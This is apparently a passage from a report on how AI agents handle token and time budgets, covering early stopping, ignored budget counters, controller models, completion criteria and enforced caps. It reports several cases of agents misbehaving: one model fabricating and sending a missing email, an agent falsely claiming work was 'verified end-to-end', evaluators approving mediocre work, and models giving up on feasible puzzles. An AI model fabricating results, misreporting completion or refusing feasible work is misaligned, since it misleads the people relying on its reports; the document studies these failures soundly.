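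In the shop's review, the agent skipped the second password file only because of what it believed about its limit, and it would have opened the file if the owner had written 60,000. Cognition informally ran the same test when it gave Sonnet 4.5 a larger window.

An actual cut-off is the easiest cause of failure to establish because the harness records it. Cut-offs ended 21 of the bottling runs, but they don't explain every poor result among those runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol could continue past the limit on the shopping searches, it still got only about half its direct score. The remaining explanations are a lack of ability or poor decisions about how to do the job.

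Anthropic (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 fell short on a computer-security benchmark because it lacked ability or because it stopped too soon. It compared single attempts with runs in which the harness told the model to keep trying if it stopped before the final goal with turns left. The average number of milestones reached rose only from 10.44 to 10.75, so stopping too soon accounted for little of what the model missed. The benchmark defines its milestones precisely, which makes it less likely that the model misunderstood the goal and needed more specific feedback than "keep trying."

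Some tasks are impossible for any agent. Anthropic has asked models to forward an email that doesn't exist. The right response is to report the problem, but in some runs the model wrote the missing email itself and sent it. The task would have looked complete, and a larger budget would have made no difference.

Opus 4.8's work on training speed fits the fourth explanation best. Its strongest attempts show that it had the ability, but in the transcripts it judged one round of improvements to be enough. If this explanation is right, an instruction such as "continue until three rounds in a row bring no improvement" should raise its average with no change in budget.

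Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also misjudged when the job was done because it misjudged the job's size. It had almost its whole budget left, so a cut-off or a shortage of tokens is not a plausible reason for stopping. Lack of ability is harder to rule out, because building a system to answer millions of items takes a different skill from answering individual items, which the model did reasonably well. Telling the model that the file had 2.6 million lines would help show whether it misread the file or lacked the ability, since a model that had only misread the file should then attempt the rest.

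The explanation for the "verified end-to-end" case is less certain, since Anthropic gives only one transcript. Claude wasn't cut off, since it wrote a final message and the session continued. It also had a tool for running the workflow, so it was probably able to run it. Anthropic mentions no limit, so the most likely explanation is that Claude treated the offline checks as sufficient. Repeating the session with the condition "not finished until one run succeeds" would test this.

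Mythos 5 was told to search a collection of papers exhaustively and "take your time to find all the connections." It made one tool call, declared that the collection contained no relevant papers, and stopped. A counter in its context showed 2.43 million tokens remaining.

Anthropic thinks a mistaken association with a nearly empty budget may have helped cause this stop, although it looks like another misjudgment of what "done" means. The evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions in words. At the final message, these descriptions included "token budget exhaustion / early termination".

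If that is right, changing the displayed number might not change anything, since the number was already very large and seems to have had no effect. A better test would be to suppress the internal pattern and check whether the search continues. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar when they strengthened and weakened emotion vectors. Anthropic cautions that the descriptions can be false, and that even a correct one shows only an association, not that the model acted on it. A belief about the budget may have caused the search to stop early, but this has not yet been demonstrated.

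Anthropic found a related pattern in a very long session where Mythos 5 was making code run faster. When the model decided to stop, the descriptions mentioned tiredness and a growing risk of errors, though its visible text didn't. People make more mistakes after hours of work, so the model may have learned from human writing to associate long sessions with stopping. The descriptions also mentioned diminishing returns, which can be a good reason to stop. To tell which reason mattered, someone would have to continue the work in a fresh session and see how much faster the code became.

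None of the four explanations accounts for a false report, because an agent that stops early for any of those reasons can still say that it did. The way training rewards the presentation of work may be part of the reason. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 and weakened its internal patterns associated with being graded while it did coding exercises from its training. The model then claimed less often to have followed the user's instructions, and its behaviour scores on the exercises fell. Anthropic regards the affected habits as mostly superficial, and the experiment didn't measure false claims of completion. If those claims arise in the same way, a larger budget won't prevent them, because training would have rewarded them regardless of how many tokens were left.

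## When agents ignore the budget instead

Some agents pay too little attention to a limit. In the bottling experiment by Sonthalia and colleagues, over a third of the runs continued until the harness cut them off, although the agents could check their remaining tokens at any time. Other experiments tested more directly whether agents pay attention to a stated budget, and several found that they don't.

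### A counter that changed nothing

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes tests in which GPT-5.4 worked on software problems from SWE-bench Verified, which Bai and colleagues also used. The agent could only run commands in a terminal, and it had 50,000 tokens for each problem. Ramp added a live counter to the prompt, showing for instance 11,431 tokens used and 38,569 remaining, along with a warning that exceeding the budget would end the run and fail the task.

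Ramp found no meaningful change in how often the agent succeeded or how many tokens and turns it used. In over 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens, with no visible effect. It also gave the agent a tool for requesting a larger budget, but the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

An agent could consider a budget without writing about it, but then its token use should have changed. The absence of requests for more tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent has little reason to ask until it is running short, and Ramp doesn't report how many of the 5,000 turns came that late.

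Ramp next made the agent choose between continuing with a larger budget and stopping when it reached its limit. The agent continued 97% of the time when the prompt made that the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the options neutrally. Changing the wording therefore changed the rate by 18 percentage points, with the code in the same state. Continuing was still sensible for the agent, because stopping meant certain failure and it faced no penalty for using more tokens.

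The 50,000 tokens were a hard limit, not an estimate, so the agent was wrong to ignore them. An agent like this would have opened the shop's second password file. But it would also have opened the file if the harness discarded any review over 30,000 tokens, and the owner would have received nothing.

Ramp concludes that companies need a separate system to control what their agents spend, and it sells software for that purpose. SiliconANGLE's *Ramp targets AI’s fastest-growing cost with expanded token spend tracking* (2026) describes this software, which gathers AI costs from several providers and warns of overruns in advance. Ramp's commercial interest doesn't make its results wrong, but the company published no figures for success or token use with and without the counter, so readers can't check how small the differences were.

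### A second model to approve the spending

Ramp also tested using a separate model as a controller. When the coding agent reached its limit, Ramp froze it and asked the controller whether the agent should continue. Ramp gave the controller the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands executed, but not the agent's own assessment of its progress.

Approving scored 1 if the agent then succeeded and 0 if it failed, while refusing always scored 1/2. The average score for approving therefore equals the agent's probability of success, so the controller should approve whenever that probability is above 1/2. Ramp used 100 frozen runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens, so a controller that always approved, always refused or tossed a coin would be right about half the time.

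In some tests, Ramp added a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was either always right or always wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Controller | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56 | 98 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 100 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 98 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 64 | 52 |
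| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 90 | 34 |

With 100 decisions, random guessing would get between 40 and 60 right about 95% of the time, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly did better than chance without advice. When Ramp gave the controllers each run's probability of success, all six made the right decision every time. They could do the arithmetic, but most couldn't judge from the state of the work whether the agent would succeed.

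Ramp writes that four of the six controllers approved almost every request, but its figures don't fit that. GPT-5.4 correctly approved 58% of the runs that would have succeeded and correctly rejected 40% of those that would have failed, which means it approved 59 of the 100. By the same calculation, the others approved between 53 and 56, so most of the controllers were closer to guessing than to approving everything.

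Moving the decision to a second model therefore doesn't guarantee a good one. If the shop's agent wrote "nearly done" in a file that the controller could read, the controller might well treat that as accurate.

### Why a budget experiment needs a placebo

Nabi and colleagues expected that telling an agent about its budget would help. People tend to adjust their effort to a specific target when they can track their progress, and an agent might do the same. They did 5,835 runs, mostly with an open 30-billion-parameter model.

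In the main comparison, the model repaired 136 short Python functions, with four runs of each function under each of five conditions. On every turn it submitted a complete new version and received the number of hidden tests that version had passed. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Cap enforced | Runs that solved the problem | Average tokens per run |
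|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| A placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap without telling the agent about it lowered the success rate by 20.0 percentage points. It also cut the tokens used per solved problem from 13,720 to 1,179, so an operator with thousands of minor repairs to make might accept the lower success rate.

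The placebo was a sentence about as long as the budget announcement that described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations and didn't mention tokens. The researchers needed it because any added sentence can change what a model writes. Announcing the cap raised the success rate by 4.4 points, but the placebo raised it by 7.2. Without the placebo, the researchers might have credited the 4.4-point gain to the budget.

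The success rate was 2.8 points lower when the cap was announced than with the placebo (95% confidence interval for the difference: −6.2 to +0.7). With a tighter cap that allowed about one attempt, it was 4.2 points lower (−8.1 to −0.2). The announcement may have done slight harm, and a large benefit is very unlikely. Nabi and colleagues don't know why the placebo helped. They tried only one wording, and its mention of an evaluation may have made a difference.

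Other ways of telling the model its budget did no better. With a countdown on every turn, the model solved 58.0% of the problems, compared with 58.7% when the harness inserted a neutral line instead. It solved 56.5% when the prompt told it to plan its work and stay within the budget, and 54.3% when the prompt warned that exceeding the budget would end the attempt. These tests used only 138 runs each, so small effects could have gone undetected.

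The condition closest to the shop owner's guess is a budget that the prompt states but nobody enforces. The success rate was 2.9 points higher than with no added sentence, but this comparison had no placebo, so the gain may again come from adding any sentence. Average token use fell by 8% but was still six times the stated budget. Much of the excess came from 121 of the 544 runs, which continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

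However, the model had almost no way to stop early. The harness kept requesting new versions until one passed or the run reached a limit on tokens, turns or time. The model could end a run itself only by sending three replies without code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowing about a cap didn't help this model work within it, but poor evidence about whether an agent that can submit unfinished work will do so.

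The results also may not extend to stronger models or larger jobs. The main model was small by current standards, and the researchers ran it in a compressed form. A second, smaller model solved 11.1% of a set of problems without a cap and none with a cap. Repairing one short function doesn't involve choosing which files to read, so there was no equivalent of the second password file to skip. Nabi and colleagues had planned to test a leading model on problems from whole repositories, but they had no budget for it.

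### Predicting how much is left to do

Even an agent that watches its budget needs to estimate how much the rest of the job will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching for information, software problems and managing a simulated warehouse.

Each model first worked through a task without having to estimate anything. The researchers then replayed the record up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. It could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. If the run later succeeded and the true amount remaining was R, a range from L to H scored

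1 − (H − L)/R if R was within the range,

0 if it wasn't,

with negative scores raised to 0. Suppose 1,000 tokens remain. A range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 500 to 900 scores nothing because it misses, and so does a range of 0 to 2,000, because it is too wide to be useful.

On software problems, the models' estimated ranges contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. How well a model did the tasks was a poor guide to how well it estimated. Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the software problems and GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, but GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true figure more often.

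The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The coding runs that Bai and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, and for Kimi K2 the difference was about 2 million tokens per problem.

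An agent that always seems to be nearly finished has little reason to stop, ask for more tokens or warn anyone. But Lin and colleagues found the models' answers were still useful. If the harness had ended each run when the model first answered "impossible", it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models gave these answers in replays, and only because the researchers asked, so an agent in the middle of a job might not volunteer the same judgement.

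Training on examples quickly raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging whether puzzles were still possible from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges improved less, and after further training with rewards they contained the true figure 47% of the time. A similar model trained on warehouse costs reached 78.5%, so some resources are easier to predict than others. Models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when they moved to a different task.

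### Search agents that did more with a counter

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that a visible budget changed what agents achieved. Their agents answered difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, and could use each tool up to 100 times. Without a budget counter, they used little of this allowance. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches and fewer than two page visits per question. It tended to stop because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

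The researchers then added a tracker that reported the remaining uses after every tool call. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from 12.6% to 14.6% on BrowseComp.

Even with only 10 uses of each tool, the tracker raised Gemini's accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about what the agent had achieved with 100 uses and no tracker. The agent with the tracker also opened nearly twice as many pages within the same limit. A visible budget can therefore make an agent use resources it would otherwise leave unused.

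The budget numbers may not explain all of the improvement, because the tracker also included advice on how to use the tools at different levels of remaining budget, and each update told the agent to make the best use of its resources. The experiment had no placebo, and in Nabi and colleagues' study, an irrelevant sentence had a 7.2-point effect on a small model.

Tool calls are also easier to manage than tokens. An agent with three searches left can plan three searches, but it can't easily tell whether 6,000 tokens will cover a file it hasn't opened. Nabi and colleagues therefore suggest that announcing a limit on rounds of work might help where announcing a token limit didn't.

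### Why some agents stop and others don't

Early stopping also occurs in recent models. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a technical report from NVIDIA, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models a tool for summarising parts of their own history and warned them when their context was nearly full. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave its answer when warned, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly made room and continued. All four had the same tool and instructions, so the difference must lie in the models.

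Training is the best-supported explanation. In experiments by Lamb and colleagues, agents that lost reward for overruns learned to adjust their steps and tokens to the stated budget, though their use of API calls depended much more on task difficulty. An agent rewarded only for success, with the same starting model and budget messages, used roughly the same amount of resources whatever the budget.

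That is a real test, but only of small models. Ramp suggests that GPT-5.4 ignored its counter because nothing in its training rewarded frugality, but it didn't test this. Kimi K3 erred in the other direction, and Devoto and colleagues guess that this is because its developers penalised overly long runs. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and no instruction about when to make room in its context, it first did so when the context was only 29% full. When the prompt told it to wait until the context was 85% full, it typically made room at about the right time.

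Errors in estimating token use could also explain both kinds of behaviour. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 4,095 for 12 disks. Some models refused nearly all of the longest puzzles on the grounds that the solution would be too long, although the researchers judged it would have fitted.

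Giving up in this way accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. For Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's reports of context anxiety, it accounted for 10.7%. An agent that tends to stop early in long coding sessions may therefore not do so in a puzzle.

Models overestimated their token use by about 24% on average when they wrote that a puzzle exceeded their limits, and underestimated it by 19% when they didn't. This fits the results in *BAGEN* well, since agents that guess too low would continue and agents that guess too high would give up. But the models made these estimates after answering, so giving up might have led to the high estimate rather than the reverse. None of these experiments tested whether changing a model's estimate would change its behaviour.

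Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct solutions that contained no complaints about length, and it gave up less than half as often. Together with Lamb and colleagues' results, this shows that training can move an agent in either direction.

Losing count of tokens can't by itself explain Ramp's result, because the counter gave GPT-5.4 an exact figure. But the counter couldn't show how many more tokens the repair would need, which models predict badly.

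The budget's size may also matter. In Bai and colleagues' runs on the same collection of problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, counting repeated text each time the harness sent it. Ramp doesn't say whether its 50,000 tokens included repeated text. If they did, the budget was a tiny fraction of what such repairs usually take, and an agent had little to gain from trying to stay within it.

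The kind of work could affect how likely an agent is to obey a given budget. A half-finished repair fails its tests, so a coding agent gains nothing by stopping at the limit. A search agent can always offer its best guess, and the shop's agent can hand in a review that looks complete. Agents may stop early mainly where an unfinished result can pass for a finished one, but none of these studies tested that.

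These studies tested budget size only in part. Nabi and colleagues tried two caps, one about 1.5 times the other, and announcing the cap had similar effects at both sizes. Lamb and colleagues tried many sizes, but mainly with agents they had trained to respond to them. To learn how an agent would treat the shop owner's guess, someone would need to give a leading model the same repository problems with budgets ranging from far too small to ample, without enforcing any of them.

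The effect of a task's length is harder to isolate. Models gave up more often on puzzles with more disks, but those puzzles were also more difficult. Nabi and colleagues' runs ended within ten turns, whereas the agents with context anxiety had often been working for hours. Devoto and colleagues imitated longer jobs by shrinking the context window, but they acknowledge that this doesn't reproduce everything about a long job. A better test would add routine steps to an easy job so that it takes hours but is no more difficult.

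## Setting limits that leave the purpose intact

Some agents stop at a stated budget and others ignore it. A requester seldom knows in advance which kind they have, so a limit has to work with both. Whether it does depends on the number, how the requester words the limit, what the software does when the agent reaches it, which work the agent does first, and who decides that the job is finished.

### Saying what the number means

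The shop owner's request gave three numbers and no reasons. A fuller version might read:

> Review the shop's code for security problems so that I can decide whether to open to customers tomorrow. I think this will take about 30,000 tokens and an 800-word report. Neither is a limit, and going over only means more tokens and more reading for me. The software will pause you at 90,000 tokens. The report is due at five o'clock, and that deadline is firm because I've booked a developer from five to six to fix what you find. Check logins, password resets and payments first. If you run short of time, skip the error pages, then the outdated packages. Don't open the customer records. Start the report with anything you were supposed to check but didn't, and why.

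Suppose the agent again reaches 28,600 tokens at 4:40 with the second password file unread. Under the original request, it was unclear whether 30,000 was a limit, and the agent stopped. Under the revised request, it is clear that the only downside of an overrun is the extra tokens used, so the agent reads the file, finds the flaw and submits 860 words at 4:50, having used 36,000 tokens. If it were already 4:58, the agent would have to submit without reading the file, but the report would open by naming that file so the developer could start there.

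An agent that knows the reason for the deadline can tell that a report at 5:02 is nearly as good as one at 5:00, while a report at 5:55 is almost worthless. Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude 4.5 also recommends explaining the motivation behind an instruction.

The fuller request takes a few minutes to write and adds fewer than 200 tokens, but an agent might treat 90,000 as the new target. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained generally used more tokens when the stated budget was higher.

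The evidence that this kind of wording works is indirect. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a game with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could open a box to check it, which shrank the prize, or commit to a box straight away. It followed the best strategy in 23% of games when the prompt stated how much checking shrank the prize but not the odds for each box, and in 94% when the prompt gave the odds too.

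Much of that jump is unsurprising, since nobody can play the game well without knowing the odds. The gains were small on more realistic tasks, where the researchers had to estimate the odds. In a test where the model could answer a question from memory or pay to look it up, its average score rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. Telling an agent the price of an overrun may therefore achieve little unless the agent also has some idea of what it is likely to find if it keeps working. The shop's owner can't supply odds, but could tell the agent that a contractor rewrote the password code in a hurry last month.

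### Measuring before choosing a size

Anthropic advises developers to run a representative set of tasks with no task budget and record how many tokens each one uses. It recommends starting with a budget at the 99th percentile, the amount that 99 runs in 100 stay within, and then testing higher and lower values.

The average is a poor choice of limit because many runs can exceed it. Suppose ten reviews of similar shops, run without a budget, use 22, 25, 28, 31, 36, 44, 52, 58, 67 and 87 thousand tokens. The average is 45 thousand, and four of the ten exceed it. The table shows what would happen if software ended every run at a given cap and an unfinished review were worthless.

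| Cap (thousands) | Reviews finished | Total tokens (thousands) | Tokens per finished review (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (the owner's guess) | 3 | 285 | 95 |
| 45 (the average) | 6 | 366 | 61 |
| 60 | 8 | 416 | 52 |
| 90 | 10 | 450 | 45 |

The tighter caps reduce the total bill but raise the price of each finished review, because the owner also pays for the runs that the software cuts off. This assumes that the long runs would have succeeded. If the 87-thousand run had kept opening the same files, ending it at 60 thousand would have saved money.

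Ten runs are too few to estimate a 99th percentile. The chance that the longest of ten reaches it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A developer would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one that long. A developer with only ten runs can take the longest and add a margin, but the result may still be too low.

Runs used to measure token use need a very high token cap or none. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats a response that reaches its cap as incomplete data, since nobody can observe how long it would have been or whether it would have ended correctly. Leaving out these runs, or recording the cap as their full length, underestimates how many tokens the task needs.

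Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran into this problem while measuring how the wording of five software tasks affected the cost of solving them. All 2,700 runs used Kimi K3 and at first had a limit of 60 turns, which stopped 112 of them. When Smékal repeated those 112 runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished. The 60-turn limit had mostly stopped runs with sparse instructions, which took more turns, so keeping it would have distorted the comparison as well as losing the work.

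Measuring costs money, but a single run can help predict a task's cost if similar tasks already have a record. Smékal used four of the tasks to learn how wording and reasoning effort change the cost, then predicted the average cost of the fifth under 32 other combinations of wording and effort. The typical error was 161% without any run of the fifth task and 36% after one run, which cost 11 cents. Multiplying the latter predictions by 1.9 gave a figure at least as high as the true average in 90% of cases. A cap on individual runs would need a larger multiplier because their costs vary around that average. The 1.9 is a rough guide at best, since it comes from only one model and five tasks.

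A developer also has to count the same tokens that the software counts towards the budget. Anthropic's sample code for measuring token use adds up only what the model writes, though a comment in it warns that tool results count too. In Anthropic's example of a short security audit, tool results made up 4,000 of the 19,000 tokens, so a developer who left them out would set the budget about a fifth too low.

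### A cap that pauses the work

When software ends a run at its cap, the requester can lose everything the agent hadn't saved. Anthropic's hosting service for agents can pause the run instead. Avilla (2026) demonstrates this in *Budgets* with an agent researching the market for software-monitoring tools. The service adds up the session's token costs, including those of any helper agents, at public list prices and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap.

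Avilla deliberately set the cap too low, at 10 cents. The agent made 11 tool calls, reached 12 cents and paused before it had written any of its report. Its files, tools and conversation stayed in place. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed without a new instruction and finished at a total cost of $1.83. If the cap had ended the run instead of pausing it, the first 12 cents would have been spent without producing a report.

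The total went over ten cents because the service checks the cap only between requests to the model, so the request that takes the total past the cap still finishes. Developers need to allow for this overshoot. They can add a cap only when they create the session, and removing it is permanent.

A cap that pauses the agent makes a wrong guess easy to correct, as long as someone is there to do it. If the shop's agent pauses at 4:30 and the owner is out until six, the developer gets no review. The service can notify a supervising program, which may raise the cap, but most of the models in Ramp's tests were poor at judging whether more tokens would lead to success. Pausing also doesn't help when the requester doesn't control the limit, as with a journal's word count.

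Whoever decides needs to know what the agent has done and what remains. Avilla's agent had left only a log of its searches. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes a better handover. When the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and name the next useful step. The software records the job as limited by its budget rather than complete. The summary also uses tokens, so a harness that enforces a cap has to reserve some for it.

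An agent may be able to avoid the pause by asking early. According to OpenAI's prompt guide, a developer can give GPT-6.2 a tool for asking the user a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. With this tool, the shop's agent could ask for more tokens at 20,000 and keep reading instead of stopping to wait for a reply.

### Doing the essential part first

Cutting an agent off does less damage if it already has something useful to hand over. Computer scientists call a method an anytime algorithm if it can be stopped at any point and still return its best answer so far, which should improve with more time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems built from these algorithms, for problems where finding the best answer is impossible or not worthwhile.

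Planning a delivery round is a simple example. A program can start with any route that visits every address, then swap pairs of stops whenever a swap makes the route shorter, so the driver can leave at any moment with a complete route. A program that works out each neighbourhood separately and joins them at the end might find a shorter route, but it doesn't produce a complete one until the last step.

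Any program of the second kind can be made interruptible by running it with an allowance of 1 minute, then restarting it with 2, then 4, then 8, and keeping the latest finished answer. If the interruption comes after the first minute, the last finished run had at least a quarter of the total time. An agent can do better if each run builds on notes from the one before.

A security review doesn't improve as smoothly as a delivery route, because a half-finished password check is worth nothing. But the agent can still choose which checks to complete first. Suppose the full review needs 36,000 tokens, with 14,000 for logins and password resets, 9,000 for payments, 8,000 for outdated packages and 5,000 for error pages. If the agent leaves the passwords until last and stops at 30,000, it has spent only 8,000 tokens on them and misses the flaw. If it follows the order in the rewritten request, it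 finishes the passwords and payments by 23,000. Stopping at 30,000 then leaves out the error pages and the last 1,000 tokens of the package check.

Reordering therefore saves the review even if the agent refuses to exceed the estimate. But somebody has to know what matters most before the work begins, and the agent may find out only halfway through. Writing an early version of the report also uses tokens, but it would have been worthwhile in the bottling runs that hit the token limit without delivering any answers, since even a crude file might have scored something.

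Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to a model's reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) and *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) both stop a model partway through its reasoning, make it answer from what it has, and measure the answer's quality. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains models for such interruptions by varying the reasoning budget at random. Its training method outperformed GRPO, a common alternative, on both interrupted and uninterrupted reasoning. These papers study reasoning that leads to one answer, so they offer only limited evidence about an agent that must choose which files to open.

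### Agreeing what counts as finished

An agent with plenty of tokens can still stop early because it thinks the job is done. The remedy is to write down beforehand how anyone could check that it is. For the shop, one criterion might be: "A test on the running site shows that a reset code issued to one customer can't change another customer's password." An agent that has read only the first file can't meet this criterion by confidently saying the job is done.

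OpenAI's guide recommends the same approach. It contrasts the goal "Improve performance" with one that requires a web service to respond within 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark and still pass its correctness tests. Cutting the response time from 180 to 135 milliseconds would satisfy the first goal but not the second.

Concrete examples seem to help more than general statements. Kimi K3 needed about 7% more turns when Smékal removed the worked cases from a specification, each of which described a starting situation, an action and the expected result. Removing a prose list of success criteria for the same behaviour had no measurable effect. Without the worked cases, the model needed 20% more turns at a low thinking setting, but only 2% more at the highest. Neither change affected how often the model solved the task, but four of the five tasks were easy enough for it to solve at least 98%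 of the time.

Someone also has to check the work against the criteria, and the agent that did the work is a poor choice. Anthropic's March 2026 account of agents that built whole applications reports that the agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. The engineer had a second agent, the evaluator, do the checking. Before each stage, the two agents negotiated what "done" would mean and how to test it. The third stage of one project, a tool for making video games, had 27 criteria for its level editor alone. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would, and a stage failed if it fell below any of several thresholds.

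For comparison, a single agent built the same tool from the same one-sentence request. Its version looked reasonable, but the game didn't work because the characters on screen didn't respond to the controls. The full harness's version was playable, with some rough edges, and cost more than 20 times as much. This is only one pair of runs, and the harness also included a planning agent that expanded the request into 16 features, so we can't attribute all of the improvement or added cost to the evaluator and its criteria.

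The evaluator was also lenient. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments were reasonable, and even then it missed some bugs.

With a newer model, Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the stages and had the evaluator check the build only after the builder had finished. On a music program that took about four hours and cost $124, the evaluator still found a recording button that switched on and off without recording anything. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the model can't do the task reliably alone.

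Anthropic now sells a version of this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer writes a list of criteria, and a separate grader judges the work without seeing the agent's context. The agent gets three rounds by default and at most 20. If it runs out, the service reports that instead of recording a success. In the company's own tests, described in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over ordinary prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The typical gain is unclear because the 10-point figure is a maximum.

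In Anthropic's coding tool, a user can set a goal, and a small model checks after every turn whether the agent has met it. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that this model can't run commands or open files, so it relies only on what appears in the conversation. Such a check might well have accepted the claim that the revenue workflow was "verified end-to-end". The guide therefore suggests conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command finishing without errors.

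An agent can also take the criteria too literally. If the shop's list covers password resets but not refunds, an agent working only to the list has no reason to check refunds, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor neglects work that earns no bonus. The owner should keep the purpose in the request alongside the tests, and ask the agent to report anything else that would make opening the shop unsafe.

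### One enforced ceiling above the guess

Letting an agent exceed an estimated budget whenever it expects to find something useful could become expensive. The agent will sometimes be wrong, and one caught in a loop may expect success on every attempt. A loop that retries a failed step for a few cents a time can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning budgets, from public reports about 21 software frameworks. Because Khan selected only overruns, the collection doesn't show how common they are, but it shows that the same failure recurs in independently written software.

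The solution is to treat the estimate as a guide and enforce a single limit well above it. In the rewritten request, the agent can decide to exceed 30,000 tokens, but it needs the owner's approval to exceed 90,000. The higher limit leaves room for the longest of the ten measured reviews and still stops a looping agent long before it uses a million tokens.

Software has to enforce the cap, because some agents ignore a limit stated in the prompt. Khan built a library that estimates the cost of each request before sending it and refuses any that would exceed the cap. With a single agent, four lines of ordinary code using the same estimates worked equally well, and neither exceeded the cap in 30 runs.

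A budget shared by several agents needs more careful accounting. If 10,000 tokens remain and two agents check the balance at the same moment, each could start a job that needs 8,000, and together they would use 16,000. When Khan tested this, the agents overspent in all 30 runs with a naive counter, but in none with a counter that made each agent reserve its share before starting.

When it reserves money, the software must assume that each request could be expensive. Khan's default estimates set aside four to six times what requests actually cost, so a ceiling close to the expected cost would block work that would have fit within it. Khan's guarantee also excludes models that charge for hidden reasoning, because the software can't bound those tokens in advance. Developers using these models have to rely mainly on the provider's controls.

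A ceiling on each job doesn't control the total. If the ten invented reviews are typical, a thousand reviews would use about 45 million tokens, but the ceilings would allow 90 million. Avilla recommends combining session caps with organisation-wide spending limits. An owner who shares a monthly allowance with a colleague might also choose a ceiling of 60,000 and accept that about one review in five will pause.

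Setting a hard limit above the estimate makes sense only when the estimate is a guess about the resources a task will need. If an election office has promised every candidate 500 words, the software should not accept more than 500.
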